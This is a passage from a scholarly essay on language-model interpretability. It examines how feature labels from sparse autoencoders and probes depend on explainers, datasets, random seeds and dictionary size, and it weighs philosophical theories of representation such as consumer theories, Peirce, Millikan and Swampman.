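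Their experiment is better evidence that a network's reader shapes its activations. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, and replaced its linear final step with an MLP. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20% (guessing would give about 1%). A network with a nonlinear reader apparently doesn't need a linear arrangement. In some runs, though, the numbers formed a circle, as earlier researchers had found in ordinary transformers, and the linear probe succeeded too.

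Ordinary transformers also contain nonlinear readers. Ivanova and colleagues point out that most steps from one layer to the next are nonlinear, so a linear probe doesn't faithfully imitate them. In the XOR example, the layer that computes $ab$ uses a combination of $a$ and $b$ that is useless to a linear probe. Saurez and colleagues themselves make an exception for the part of attention that decides which positions to copy from.

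They also predict that a word's own activation supplies the direction for its concept. To test this, they used the activation for "France" to recognise phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". With five countries, the best attention head in Llama 3 8B was right 83% of the time, and the best in GPT-2 Small 38%. GPT-2 has the same linear interfaces but may have learned less about countries. That wouldn't explain its result on emotions, because its output picked the right one of six emotions for about 50% of sentences. Its best head, using the directions of the emotion words, was right for 17%, no better than guessing. Each test used a single head, so GPT-2 may spread this information over several heads, or store it along directions other than those of the emotion words.

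## How much of a label comes from the labeller, the data and the dictionary?

A feature label depends on even more choices than a probe's direction does, because someone must train a dictionary, choose the texts and pick an explainer. Researchers have varied each of these choices, and the network, to see how much the labels change.

If two explainers describe feature 31936 in Llama differently, the feature itself hasn't changed, so we can test on new text which label better predicts its activity. If somebody retrains the autoencoder, the new dictionary may contain nothing like feature 31936. That doesn't refute the old label, because the old encoder would still give the same activity for the same text.

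### Several explainers, one feature

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, collected three labels for each of 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. The explainers were Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label received three scores: fuzzing, detection, and a third that compares an embedding of the label with embeddings of the passages. To measure agreement, they split the labels into phrases and grouped phrases with similar meanings. With three explainers, a feature's agreement score is

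$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_k \frac{n_k - 1}{2}\,W_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of explainers with a phrase in group $k$, and $W_k$ is the total weight of the phrases in that group. Each explainer has a weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases.

Suppose the three explainers had each labelled feature 31936 with one phrase, two about verbs in "-s" and one about film titles. The verb group would contribute $\frac{1}{2} \times 2 = 1$ and the title group nothing, so $S$ would be 1/3. If the third explainer had also written about verbs, $S$ would be 1, the highest possible score, even though the label fails on "checks" and "signs". Explainers that learned from similar text can easily share a mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the risk of shared biases, so they use the other scores as a separate check.

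Those scores were a weak check. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting the features with the team's software, and judged 45% to 51% of them to be well explained. They judged that the explainers had missed a pattern in only 5% to 9% of features. In most of the rest, they found no coherent pattern to describe, which is a fault of the dictionary. An automatic rule based on scores and thresholds classified 58% of these patternless features as "well explained".

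The percentages for the whole dictionary are rough, because each expert gave a final category by hand to at most 106 features and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. On a reference set that one of the paper's authors compiled with help from Claude, the experts' judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect, while the classifiers' scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The order in which the experts read things also affected their results. One expert read the label "missing" for feature 10361, found few matches in the passages and rejected it, then later accepted it after noticing phrases like "citation omitted".

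The design does not isolate the explainer's contribution. Llama received twenty passages per feature, while the GPT and Gemini labels came from Neuronpedia, which had used different inputs. Two labels could therefore differ because of the passages rather than the explainer.

### The same neuron in other texts

A feature's label can depend heavily on the passages the labeller reads. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took one collection of text at a time and read the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron in BERT's final layer. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia it responded most to sentences about dated historical events, and in novels to sentences about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections, the neurons they examined had an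 average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

They attribute this to the geometry of BERT's activation space. The four collections occupy different regions of the space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different part of it in each collection. Sentences that are close together tend to be about similar things, so the top ten usually have something in common. This is true of almost any direction. Two annotators both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of sentences for neurons and 27 of 33 sets for random directions, but in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences was therefore no evidence that the neuron was special.

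Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an illusion, but each description was true of the collection it came from. "Among Quora questions, neuron 221 is most active on ones about songs" is a fact about a neuron and a website, and results from Wikipedia can't disprove it. The mistake was to drop the words about Quora. Labels on Neuronpedia usually don't name a dataset in the first place.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests how much this omission matters by keeping the labels fixed and changing the text. It uses Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A simple rule converts one alphabet into the other, so the same sentence can appear in both with the same words and meaning.

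Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma 3 27B and chose features whose labels described subject matter and that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. Karne then counted how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
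| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

One feature at layer 53, labelled "political leaders", was active on a sentence about a leader called Hu in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The order of the columns roughly follows how common each kind of text is on the web. Karne suggests that labels describe a feature's behaviour on the languages and scripts the model saw most often in training.

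Labels by Claude and Gemini gave nearly the same ratio between the two Serbian scripts (1.35 and 1.36 at layer 53), and Karne infers that the fault lies in the features, not the labellers. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the wording of a label only helped to decide which features to test. The results were much the same without that filter, so changing the labeller could hardly have changed the ratio. Karne also recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, and a feature that was inactive there may have been active earlier. Still, somebody who used this feature to find text about politicians would find less of it in Cyrillic, and nothing in the label indicates this.

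### Retraining the dictionary

So far the feature has stayed the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same network and the same text, in the same order, and changed only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's initial weights.

Features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired them using an algorithm that finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once for the encoder's directions and once for the decoder's, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times with a similarity of at least 0.7. For a small model, Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features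 shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

Features without a partner can still have good labels. One had a label about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, which scored 0.865 for detection. The closest available match in the second dictionary had a label about characters embedded in longer words, which scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair to illustrate the point, and features that recur in more runs have better scores on average. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features a model actually uses.

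A later study suggests that much of this variation is less serious than it seems. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one run had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with 42% or 30%, because the dictionaries were smaller and the test for a match was looser.

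Removing unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their being active less often. GPT-5 could also tell the two groups apart from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones.

Although the unstable directions differed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of activation space. The unstable features from different runs seem to be like survey grids laid over the same field at different angles, which give each tree different coordinates.

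*PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve equations from physics. It reports that three autoencoders trained on the same network had an average similarity of only about 0.35, while a measure of causal localisation was stable across retrained physics networks. It concludes that localisation is intrinsic to the network and not to any one dictionary. But to support that conclusion, the measure would have to be stable across retrained autoencoders.

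### Changing the dictionary's size

Researchers choose a dictionary's size deliberately, unlike its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that no size is the right one. By "canonical" they mean a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

One test of completeness moved features from a larger GPT-2 dictionary into a smaller one. Some of them took the place of features the smaller dictionary already had. Others improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing something. For instance, the dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the dictionary of 768.

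They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features, to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces with labels such as scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's pieces, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions. A direction can also be a sum of others without the network using it as a sum, as Grindrod's strips of cut-up words illustrate.

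Leask and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a network represents a blue square as $b + s$, where $b$ and $s$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 for "blue" and "square". A dictionary with separate features for colours and shapes needs two active features of strength 1, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. A dictionary with a feature for blue squares, in the direction $(b+s)/\sqrt{2}$, needs only that feature at strength $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstructions are perfect. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with room for nine features would have a lower penalty if it learned all nine combinations instead of the six colours and shapes, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

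Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best recent case for the other side in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ "atoms" from a fixed list. They prove that if the atoms occur in every combination and their strengths vary freely, no other exact dictionary, of any size, can manage with fewer than $K$ active features, and any with fewer features in total than there are atoms must sometimes use at least $2K$. The blue-square dictionary works if blue and square always have equal strength, which breaks the assumption that strengths vary freely. A single combined direction can't rebuild $2b + s$.

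The theorem assumes that atoms exist, which Leask and colleagues doubt, so Peng and colleagues tested its consequences. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas principal component analysis, a standard alternative, usually produced no shared directions and never more than 15%. Some broad features, such as one for words starting with "a", became harder to find as dictionaries grew, then returned in the largest ones.

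Some confusing features split into more sensible ones in larger dictionaries. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, one feature responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots in the *Transformers* films. The largest dictionary had separate features for these. An explainer would have struggled to label the original feature because the dictionary was too small.

These results conflict less with the ones about seeds than they seem to. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary, and the common features were the most likely to persist. Paulo and Belrose also found that features that were active more often were generally more likely to recur. Barez and colleagues describe the same pattern in the wider literature and recommend that researchers report how stable their features are. For rare features, which make up most of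 a large dictionary, the choice of dictionary still matters a lot.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Labels for an untrained network can score as well as labels for a trained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of a similar size and trained autoencoders on the resulting networks' activations. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, fuzzing scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. Scores fell almost to chance in a control that fed the trained network fresh noise in place of each word. Smaller models showed a clearer gap between trained and random weights.

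Labels for features in a random network can be correct. The network gives every occurrence of "lion" a similar starting vector, so it can easily have a direction that responds to "lion". Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while the trained network's features covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. A high score shows that a label fits a feature's activity, which can happen even if the network has learned nothing. A random network's response to "lion" is as intrinsic to it as a trained network's.

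*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse, keeping the trained network and restricting the dictionary. It either froze the encoder or decoder at random values or kept the decoder's directions near random starting points. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit the model's behaviour. However, the loosest restriction, on the decoder's directions, still let each one turn by up to 37°, which leaves room for a good deal of learning.

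### Gloss, pattern or projection?

Philosophers disagree about what this variation means. Frances Egan holds that a computational theory of the mind specifies only the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. In her view, theorists add talk of what the mechanism's states represent as a gloss, to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain. In David Marr's theory of vision, for example, cells compute a certain function of the light falling on the eye, and we call them edge detectors because in our surroundings the result usually indicates edges. In different surroundings, the same cells could compute the same function but deserve a different gloss.

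Egan's view fits the evidence about data fairly well, since "Political leaders" is a reasonable gloss for someone who studies English news but a poor one for someone monitoring Serbian. It also fits Leask and colleagues' advice to choose a dictionary's size to suit the task. But the view is awkward to apply to features because Egan takes the mathematical function to be a fact about the mechanism. The function that determines feature 31936's activity includes an encoder that researchers built, and Llama doesn't need to compute that function.

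Daniel Dennett treats patterns as more real than that. In 1991 he argued that a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than listing it piece by piece. His best example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. Someone who knows about gliders can predict what will happen much faster than someone who works out each cell, but they have to look at the grid in the right way to see the gliders.

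An autoencoder's training objective is close to Dennett's test for real patterns, since it rewards accurate descriptions that use few features. Dennett also accepted that two people might describe the same data with different patterns, one simpler and one more accurate, and that there might be no further fact about who was right. The same could be true of two dictionaries of different sizes. But Korznikov and colleagues' restricted dictionaries, whose directions are nearly random, reconstructed activations nearly as well as trained ones (0.79 against 0.85 of the variance). If those directions also count as real patterns, calling a feature real does little to distinguish it from a nearly random one.

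John Searle took the most sceptical position, arguing in 1990 that computation is not a physical property, because somebody has to decide which physical states count as 0s and 1s. He said the wall behind him contained some pattern of moving molecules with the same structure as WordStar, a word processor. Requiring the right causal connections between states might exclude the wall, but in his view, whether any states count as symbols would still depend on an observer.

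If Searle is right, feature labels are observer-relative, but so is the fact that Llama has 8 billion parameters. His argument applies equally to good and bad labels, and to trained and random networks, so it can't explain the differences in these experiments. Once we agree to read the chip's voltages as numbers, we can't choose whether a sentence produces an activity of 12.44 or zero. Searle would probably have agreed, since he thought there were objective facts about money even though money depends on us.

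### When is disagreement just error?

A realist can accept every result so far and still deny that labels are relative to anything. If two thermometers in the same room read 19 and 23 degrees, at least one of them is wrong, and their disagreement doesn't show that temperature depends on thermometers.

Autoencoders can be wrong. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare, and tested four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mostly the common ones. Such failures could explain why dictionaries for real networks differ.

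To tell error from relativity, we need to know when two good instruments should agree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two dictionaries, one trained on all the activations and one on a random fraction of them, will come to match as the data grows if four conditions hold:

1. Both training runs have the same objective and design.
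2. There is enough data for the samples to reflect the whole.
3. Training gets close to the best solution for its data.
4. All the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order.

Failures of the second and third conditions are errors, and more data or better training should reduce them. But if the fourth condition fails, even perfect instruments would give different results. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar condition to define when an autoencoder is identifiable. The first condition fails whenever researchers compare dictionaries of different sizes. The disagreements that Leask and colleagues found are therefore not evidence of error, just as differences between a road map and a geological map of the same county are not evidence of bad surveying.

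Some of the disagreement between dictionaries of the same size looks like error. Ghosh and colleagues compared smaller training runs on Gemma 2 2B with a run on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of features had a strict match in the large run, and with 50 million, 29% did. Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increased the overlap between seeds. If these curves continued towards 100%, the realist would have a strong case. But the unstable features in GPT-2 look more like a failure of the fourth condition, since different runs describe the same region with different directions. This relativity is fairly harmless because the descriptions can be translated into each other, like the surveyors' grids.

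Even if large dictionaries converged on the same features, their agreement could depend on the training objective as well as the network's activations. Every sparse autoencoder has some pressure towards sparsity, and that pressure could lead all large dictionaries to include a feature for blue squares. Agreement between methods with different biases would be better evidence, just as we trust a temperature more when a mercury thermometer and an electrical sensor agree on it. Peirce's final interpretant, the description that unlimited testing would support, presupposes that investigators can correct for their instruments' biases in this way.

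The realist's position is already strong for a single feature. Different explainers and text samples produce different labels, but the feature's activity on any new sentence is fixed, so we can test the labels against it. Two dictionaries are harder to compare this way, because "blue" can accurately label a feature in one and "blue square" a feature in the other. To find out which of them the network uses as a unit, we would have to look at what its later layers do with the activation.

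## Can the rest of the network be the interpreter?

Consumer theories of representation hold that what a state represents depends on how another part of the system, its consumer, uses it. On these theories, the later layers are the right place to look for a feature's interpreter. In Ruth Millikan's example, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and the other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger nearby, so for Millikan the slap means danger. It would still mean danger if most slaps were false alarms, because its meaning depends on the condition in which diving has helped beavers survive, not on what usually causes the slap.

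A theory of this kind has an answer to Fodor's disjunction problem. A horse in bad light may activate the same state as a dog, but the state can still represent dogs if the rest of the system responds in ways that suit dogs and not horses. Landau and Keren explain that Millikan takes the relevant function from evolutionary history. Nicholas Shea also allows learning and design to supply it, so his version could apply to a trained network. In Peirce's terms, the consumer's response would be the interpretant in the processing triad.

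### Testing for grammatical number

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas from these theories into tests. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use.** The system uses that information to perform a task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** An activation could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

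Harding illustrates them with a hypothetical experiment on the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us." A model such as BERT should fill the gap with "waves" because the subject, "man", is singular, even though "children" is closer. To test for information, researchers train a probe to predict from an activation $h$ whether the subject is singular or plural.

Success at this stage doesn't show use, as we saw with the features that moved a truth probe but changed few of Gemma's answers. So the researchers next alter $h$ to remove the information about number. They can't observe directly how the later layers decode it, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins. She considers every successful probe $g$ that resembles something the later layers could plausibly compute, such as a small linear one. An intervention $a$ removes the information only if it makes all of these probes less certain:

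$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the probe's prediction. A probe that assigns 99% probability to "singular" has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and one that assigns 50% to each answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Probes for other properties must give nearly the same predictions as before the intervention. Otherwise the intervention might also scramble the model's analysis of which words depend on which, and the verb would go wrong for that reason instead. No experiment can check every possible probe or every other property, so the evidence is always a matter of degree.

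If the later layers use the information, the model should now give "waves" and "wave" roughly equal probability. Worse performance alone wouldn't show that they use it. Harding quotes a reviewer's example of a model that gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%. A change to 50% each would be evidence that the later layers use information about grammatical number, but a change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not, because the singular verb would still get 99%.

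Researchers can also set the number to a chosen value $q$, by bringing every probe's prediction closer to it:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, g(a(h))) < D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, g(h))$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far a prediction is from the target. If the target is "certainly plural", a probe that gives "plural" a probability of 1% is $\log_2(1/0.01) \approx 6.6$ bits away, and one that gives it 90% is 0.15 bits away. If the model then writes "wave", its later layers have responded as if "the man" were plural.

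In this case, the researchers created the error. Harding's test for an error the model makes on its own reverses the procedure. Suppose BERT had predicted "wave" without any intervention. The researchers would set the number to singular, which is correct, and leave everything else unchanged. If BERT then predicted "waves", the original activation had misrepresented the subject's number. If it still predicted "wave", the error would have another cause.

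*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a similar experiment with the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, then used probes to determine from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed an activation to correspond to a white tile on square e4 instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is much better evidence of representation than the probe's accuracy alone.

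### Must a representation be able to go wrong?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts versions of the first two criteria but rejects the third. He imagines a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with this map as with a perfect one. Someone who always lines up an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost. Yetman concludes that a representation's accuracy doesn't by itself explain success or failure.

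He is right about that, but Harding's third criterion requires only that errors be possible, and the Toronto map meets it, since it puts most streets in the wrong place. Chalmers has a better objection. He treats information and use as principles that determine what a state represents, based on what causes the state and what the state causes. He treats the possibility of error as a condition that any adequate theory of content must satisfy. On this view, we wouldn't need to test each feature separately for misrepresentation, but we should reject a theory on which the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature represents whatever activates it, because then the feature could never be wrong.

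Yetman also objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. A map of Toronto helps to explain all of its owner's trips, and a state that represents grammatical number should also help to explain more than one kind of behaviour, such as the choice of verb and the choice between "he" and "they". Harding stipulates the task to avoid the question of whether a network's states have meaning independently of human interpretation. As a result, a researcher chooses the standard for what counts as an error, even though the information and its use are facts about the network.

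### What activates a feature and what it does

A feature can also get different labels depending on whether we look at the information it carries or at how the network uses it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual input-based labels with output-based ones. One output-based method multiplies a feature's direction by the unembedding matrix to find the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most. Another amplifies the feature while the model processes random text and finds the tokens whose scores change most. In both cases, an explainer turns the list of tokens into a label.

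They tested every label in two ways. To test inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature, based on the label, and five that shouldn't. To test outputs, they had the model under study generate text with the feature amplified, then with each of two random features amplified. A judge chose which of the three sets of texts fitted the label, so a guess would be right a third of the time. Input-based labels generally did better on the first test and output-based labels on the second, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results.

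The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B.

| How the two labels were related | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| Output label more general than input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

In an example of the second kind, a feature was active on text about business and competition, but amplifying it promoted words about war. It makes sense as a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", an interpretation that neither label alone would have suggested. The sample included only labels that had passed both tests, so it may understate how often the two kinds of label conflict.

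Output labels can even help researchers find inputs that activate a feature. In some of Gemma's dictionaries, up to 29% of the features were "dead", meaning that no text in the sample had activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the tokens these features would affect. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features they sampled from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from the MLP layers.

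Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, dispense with sample texts and explainers and look only at weights. They treat a feature as a pair, with an encoder column $w_{\text{enc}}$ that determines when it is active and a decoder row $w_{\text{dec}}$ that determines what it contributes. They compare each with the model's own vocabulary:

$$\ell_E = w_{\text{enc}} W_E^{\top}, \qquad \ell_U = \text{Norm}(w_{\text{dec}})\, W_U$$

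$W_E$ turns input tokens into vectors, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The highest numbers in $\ell_E$ therefore belong to tokens that tend to switch the feature on, and the highest in $\ell_U$ belong to tokens the feature promotes. A feature passes on the input or output side if its top tokens on that side form a coherent group. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

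Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, and the results for the two sides were similar. Llama 3.1 8B uses separate vectors, and the results differed. On the output side, almost no features passed in the early layers and over 50% passed in the last. On the input side, the pass rate was very high at first and negligible after the first third of the network. The exact percentages depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but the trends were much the same when they varied them. So an early feature in Llama may have a good label for what it recognises but none for what it predicts, and the reverse may be true of a late feature.

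Liu and Deng checked the output side by removing features. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, removing a feature that had passed changed the score of its top token more than removing a similar feature that had failed. This is hardly surprising, because they had selected these features for pointing towards that token, and the residual stream carries the contribution forward to the output. Their attention results are more informative. Removing features that should affect a position's attention query typically changed attention at least 43 times as much as removing comparison features. A list of words would be a poor label for such a feature, because it mainly affects which positions the next layer copies from.

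### Coffee and coffins

Steering means amplifying or suppressing a feature to change a model's output. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used steering to check feature labels in Llama 3.1 8B. A layer 18 feature labeled as coffee-related behaved as expected. It was active on mentions of coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed Llama's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

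Another feature, at layer 29, had the label "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". The researchers gave Llama the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Normally the model wrote about a coffin. When they strongly suppressed the feature, it used words like "casket" instead.

The label was wrong, but the feature's inputs and effects agreed with each other. Llama could still write about the box after the feature was suppressed, so suppression had removed a spelling and not an idea. A consumer theory would say that the feature represents the token "coff". The same reasoning could apply to a feature labeled as exposure to hazards and influential experiences. That feature was also active on "exposure" in a passage about photography, and suppressing it made the word less frequent there. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether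 this feature combines several concepts or just has a bad label. A feature for the word "exposure" would explain both results.

Steering provides only limited evidence. The coffee feature at layer 18 needed a steering coefficient of 2, but a feature for sadness needed 10, one for lists up to 15, and the "coff" feature −20. Steering tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and often had little effect in late ones. A consumer theory concerns what the later layers do with a state in normal operation, which doesn't include receiving far more of a feature than usual. Removing a feature on text where it is naturally active is usually a fairer test. The researchers also chose their examples by hand, so we can't tell how common labels like the one for "coff" are.

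### Is it only one layer pushing the next?

All of these experiments are about causes. A text causes an activation, that activation causes another in the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces a word. Someone could object that this is only a chain of cause-and-effect pairs, like a row of dominoes, and that no part of it interprets any other part.

Peirce drew the same contrast in a 1907 manuscript, where he wrote that the action of a sign, unlike ordinary cause and effect, is not "resolvable into actions between pairs" (CP 5.484). He also discussed a thermometer connected to a heating system to keep the temperature steady, which he said we normally call "automatic regulation" and think of as the opposite of a sign's action (CP 5.473). On a consumer theory, the heating system would be a consumer of the thermometer's state, but Peirce's remark suggests that being a consumer isn't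 enough to make something an interpreter.

Peirce's sunflower in CP 2.274 seems to set a lower standard, since it only has to become able to produce another sunflower that turns as it does. The second flower is an effect of the first and also has the same relation to the sun. A layer of a network could meet a similar condition if its state tracks the grammatical number of "man" and causes a state in a later layer that also tracks it. But dominoes come close to meeting this condition too, because the ninth domino's fall tracks the push that started the row and causes the tenth domino's fall, which also tracks the push.

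Dominoes can't fall by mistake, however. On T. L. Short's reading of Peirce's mature theory, a response interprets a sign only if it serves some purpose that the sign's object bears on. Suppose a deer runs from a rustle in the bushes. Running serves to escape predators, so the deer has taken the rustle as a sign of one, and if the wind caused the rustle, the deer was wrong. This is close to Millikan's account of the beavers, with purpose in place of evolutionary function.

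Training can give a language model a standard of success, even if the model doesn't have purposes in the way a deer does. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. If the later layers produce a plural verb whenever a certain state is high, they probably do so because this response helped to predict verbs during training. By that standard, the response is correct when the subject is plural and mistaken when it is singular, whether or not a researcher examines it.

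Once there is a standard, three things matter together. Suppose that the state can be high or low, and that training could have produced later layers that respond to it in either of two ways. The verb agrees with the subject in exactly these four cases:

| Subject | State | Later layers produce a plural verb when the state is |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | Low | High |
| Plural | High | High |
| Singular | High | Low |
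| Plural | Low | Low |

If we write singular, low and, in the last column, "high" as 0, and their alternatives as 1, this is the even-sum relation again, which we can't distinguish from its opposite using pairwise facts. Knowing that the state is high and the subject plural doesn't tell us whether the network will get the verb right unless we also know how the later layers respond. So even if every cause in the network involves only a pair, whether a state leads to the right response can depend on three things at once.

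This is only a partial reply. Training fixes how the later layers respond, so in a finished network only one half of the table applies, and a list of states and subjects leaves nothing out. The critic can also say that training is just more causes. But the neurons of the gardener who sees a molehill also affect one another by ordinary causes, so an objection that excludes Llama on this ground alone would exclude him too. Peirce would probably answer that habits and laws are real over and above the events that conform to them. A network's weights resemble a habit in this respect, because they determine how it would respond even to activations that never occur.

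*Making Meaning* (Kearney and Oxton, 2019) applies Peirce to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It expresses his categories in terms of general value functions, which are predictions of how much of some signal a system will receive if it behaves in a certain way. The paper argues that predictions are essential to making meaning but are not enough on their own to build a set of concepts for describing the world. Such a system can keep checking its predictions against incoming signals. A language model whose weights no longer change gets no such correction, so its standard of correctness has to come from earlier training or from someone who evaluates it now.

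### Which standard does training set?

Training rewards a language model for predicting text, whether or not the text is grammatical. People sometimes write "the key to the cabinets are" because they match the verb to the nearer noun, so a model that gives "are" some probability in this position may be predicting human writing well. The internal state that produces this probability might misrepresent the subject's number by the standard of grammar and still help the model make the predictions that training rewards.

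Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make a related point about truth in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They argue that a system's goal doesn't settle how the system achieves it, in reply to critics who say a language model can't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Evolution selects for reproduction, but humans track the truth in some areas because it helps. Similarly, a model could track grammatical number because this helps to predict text. That explains how the model could represent number, but it doesn't establish whether "are" is an error.

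Later stages of training make this harder. Harding points out that pre-training and fine-tuning have different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should also count. Training also rewards whole outputs rather than single states, so some states may be by-products with no function. It never rewards the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, because researchers train the autoencoder afterwards with a different objective. The tests on feature 31936 measured only what activates it, not what Llama's later layers do with it, so on a consumer theory they can't settle whether it represents verbs, the word "Hates" or nothing.

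A standard based on training explains a difference that label scores don't capture. In a network with random weights, a direction can respond to "lion" and have an accurate label. But no later layer has been trained to use that response successfully, so on this view the direction doesn't represent lions.

### An accidental copy of Llama

On all of these theories, content is a relational property of the feature because it depends partly on the later layers that use the feature. Copying the feature's direction into another model would leave those layers behind. The theories disagree about what else a duplicate must include to have the same content.

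| Version | What fixes the content |
|---|---|
| Yetman | Information the system can exploit, and the state's causal role in its behaviour |
| Harding | Information and use in a task that the researcher specifies |
| Shea | Use that learning, design or evolution has stabilised |
| Millikan | The function that a history of selection has given the state |

Donald Davidson's "Swampman" separates the first two from the others. In it, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a human being, with no past. A faulty disk could likewise produce, by chance, the same 8 billion numbers as Llama's weights. This accidental Llama would assign the same probabilities as the original to "waves" and "wave", and would respond in the same way to all of Harding's interventions. If present use determines content, its states have the same content as Llama's, at least for properties of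 text such as grammatical number. The content is then intrinsic to the network, although a standard of correctness still has to come from outside if a researcher stipulates the task.

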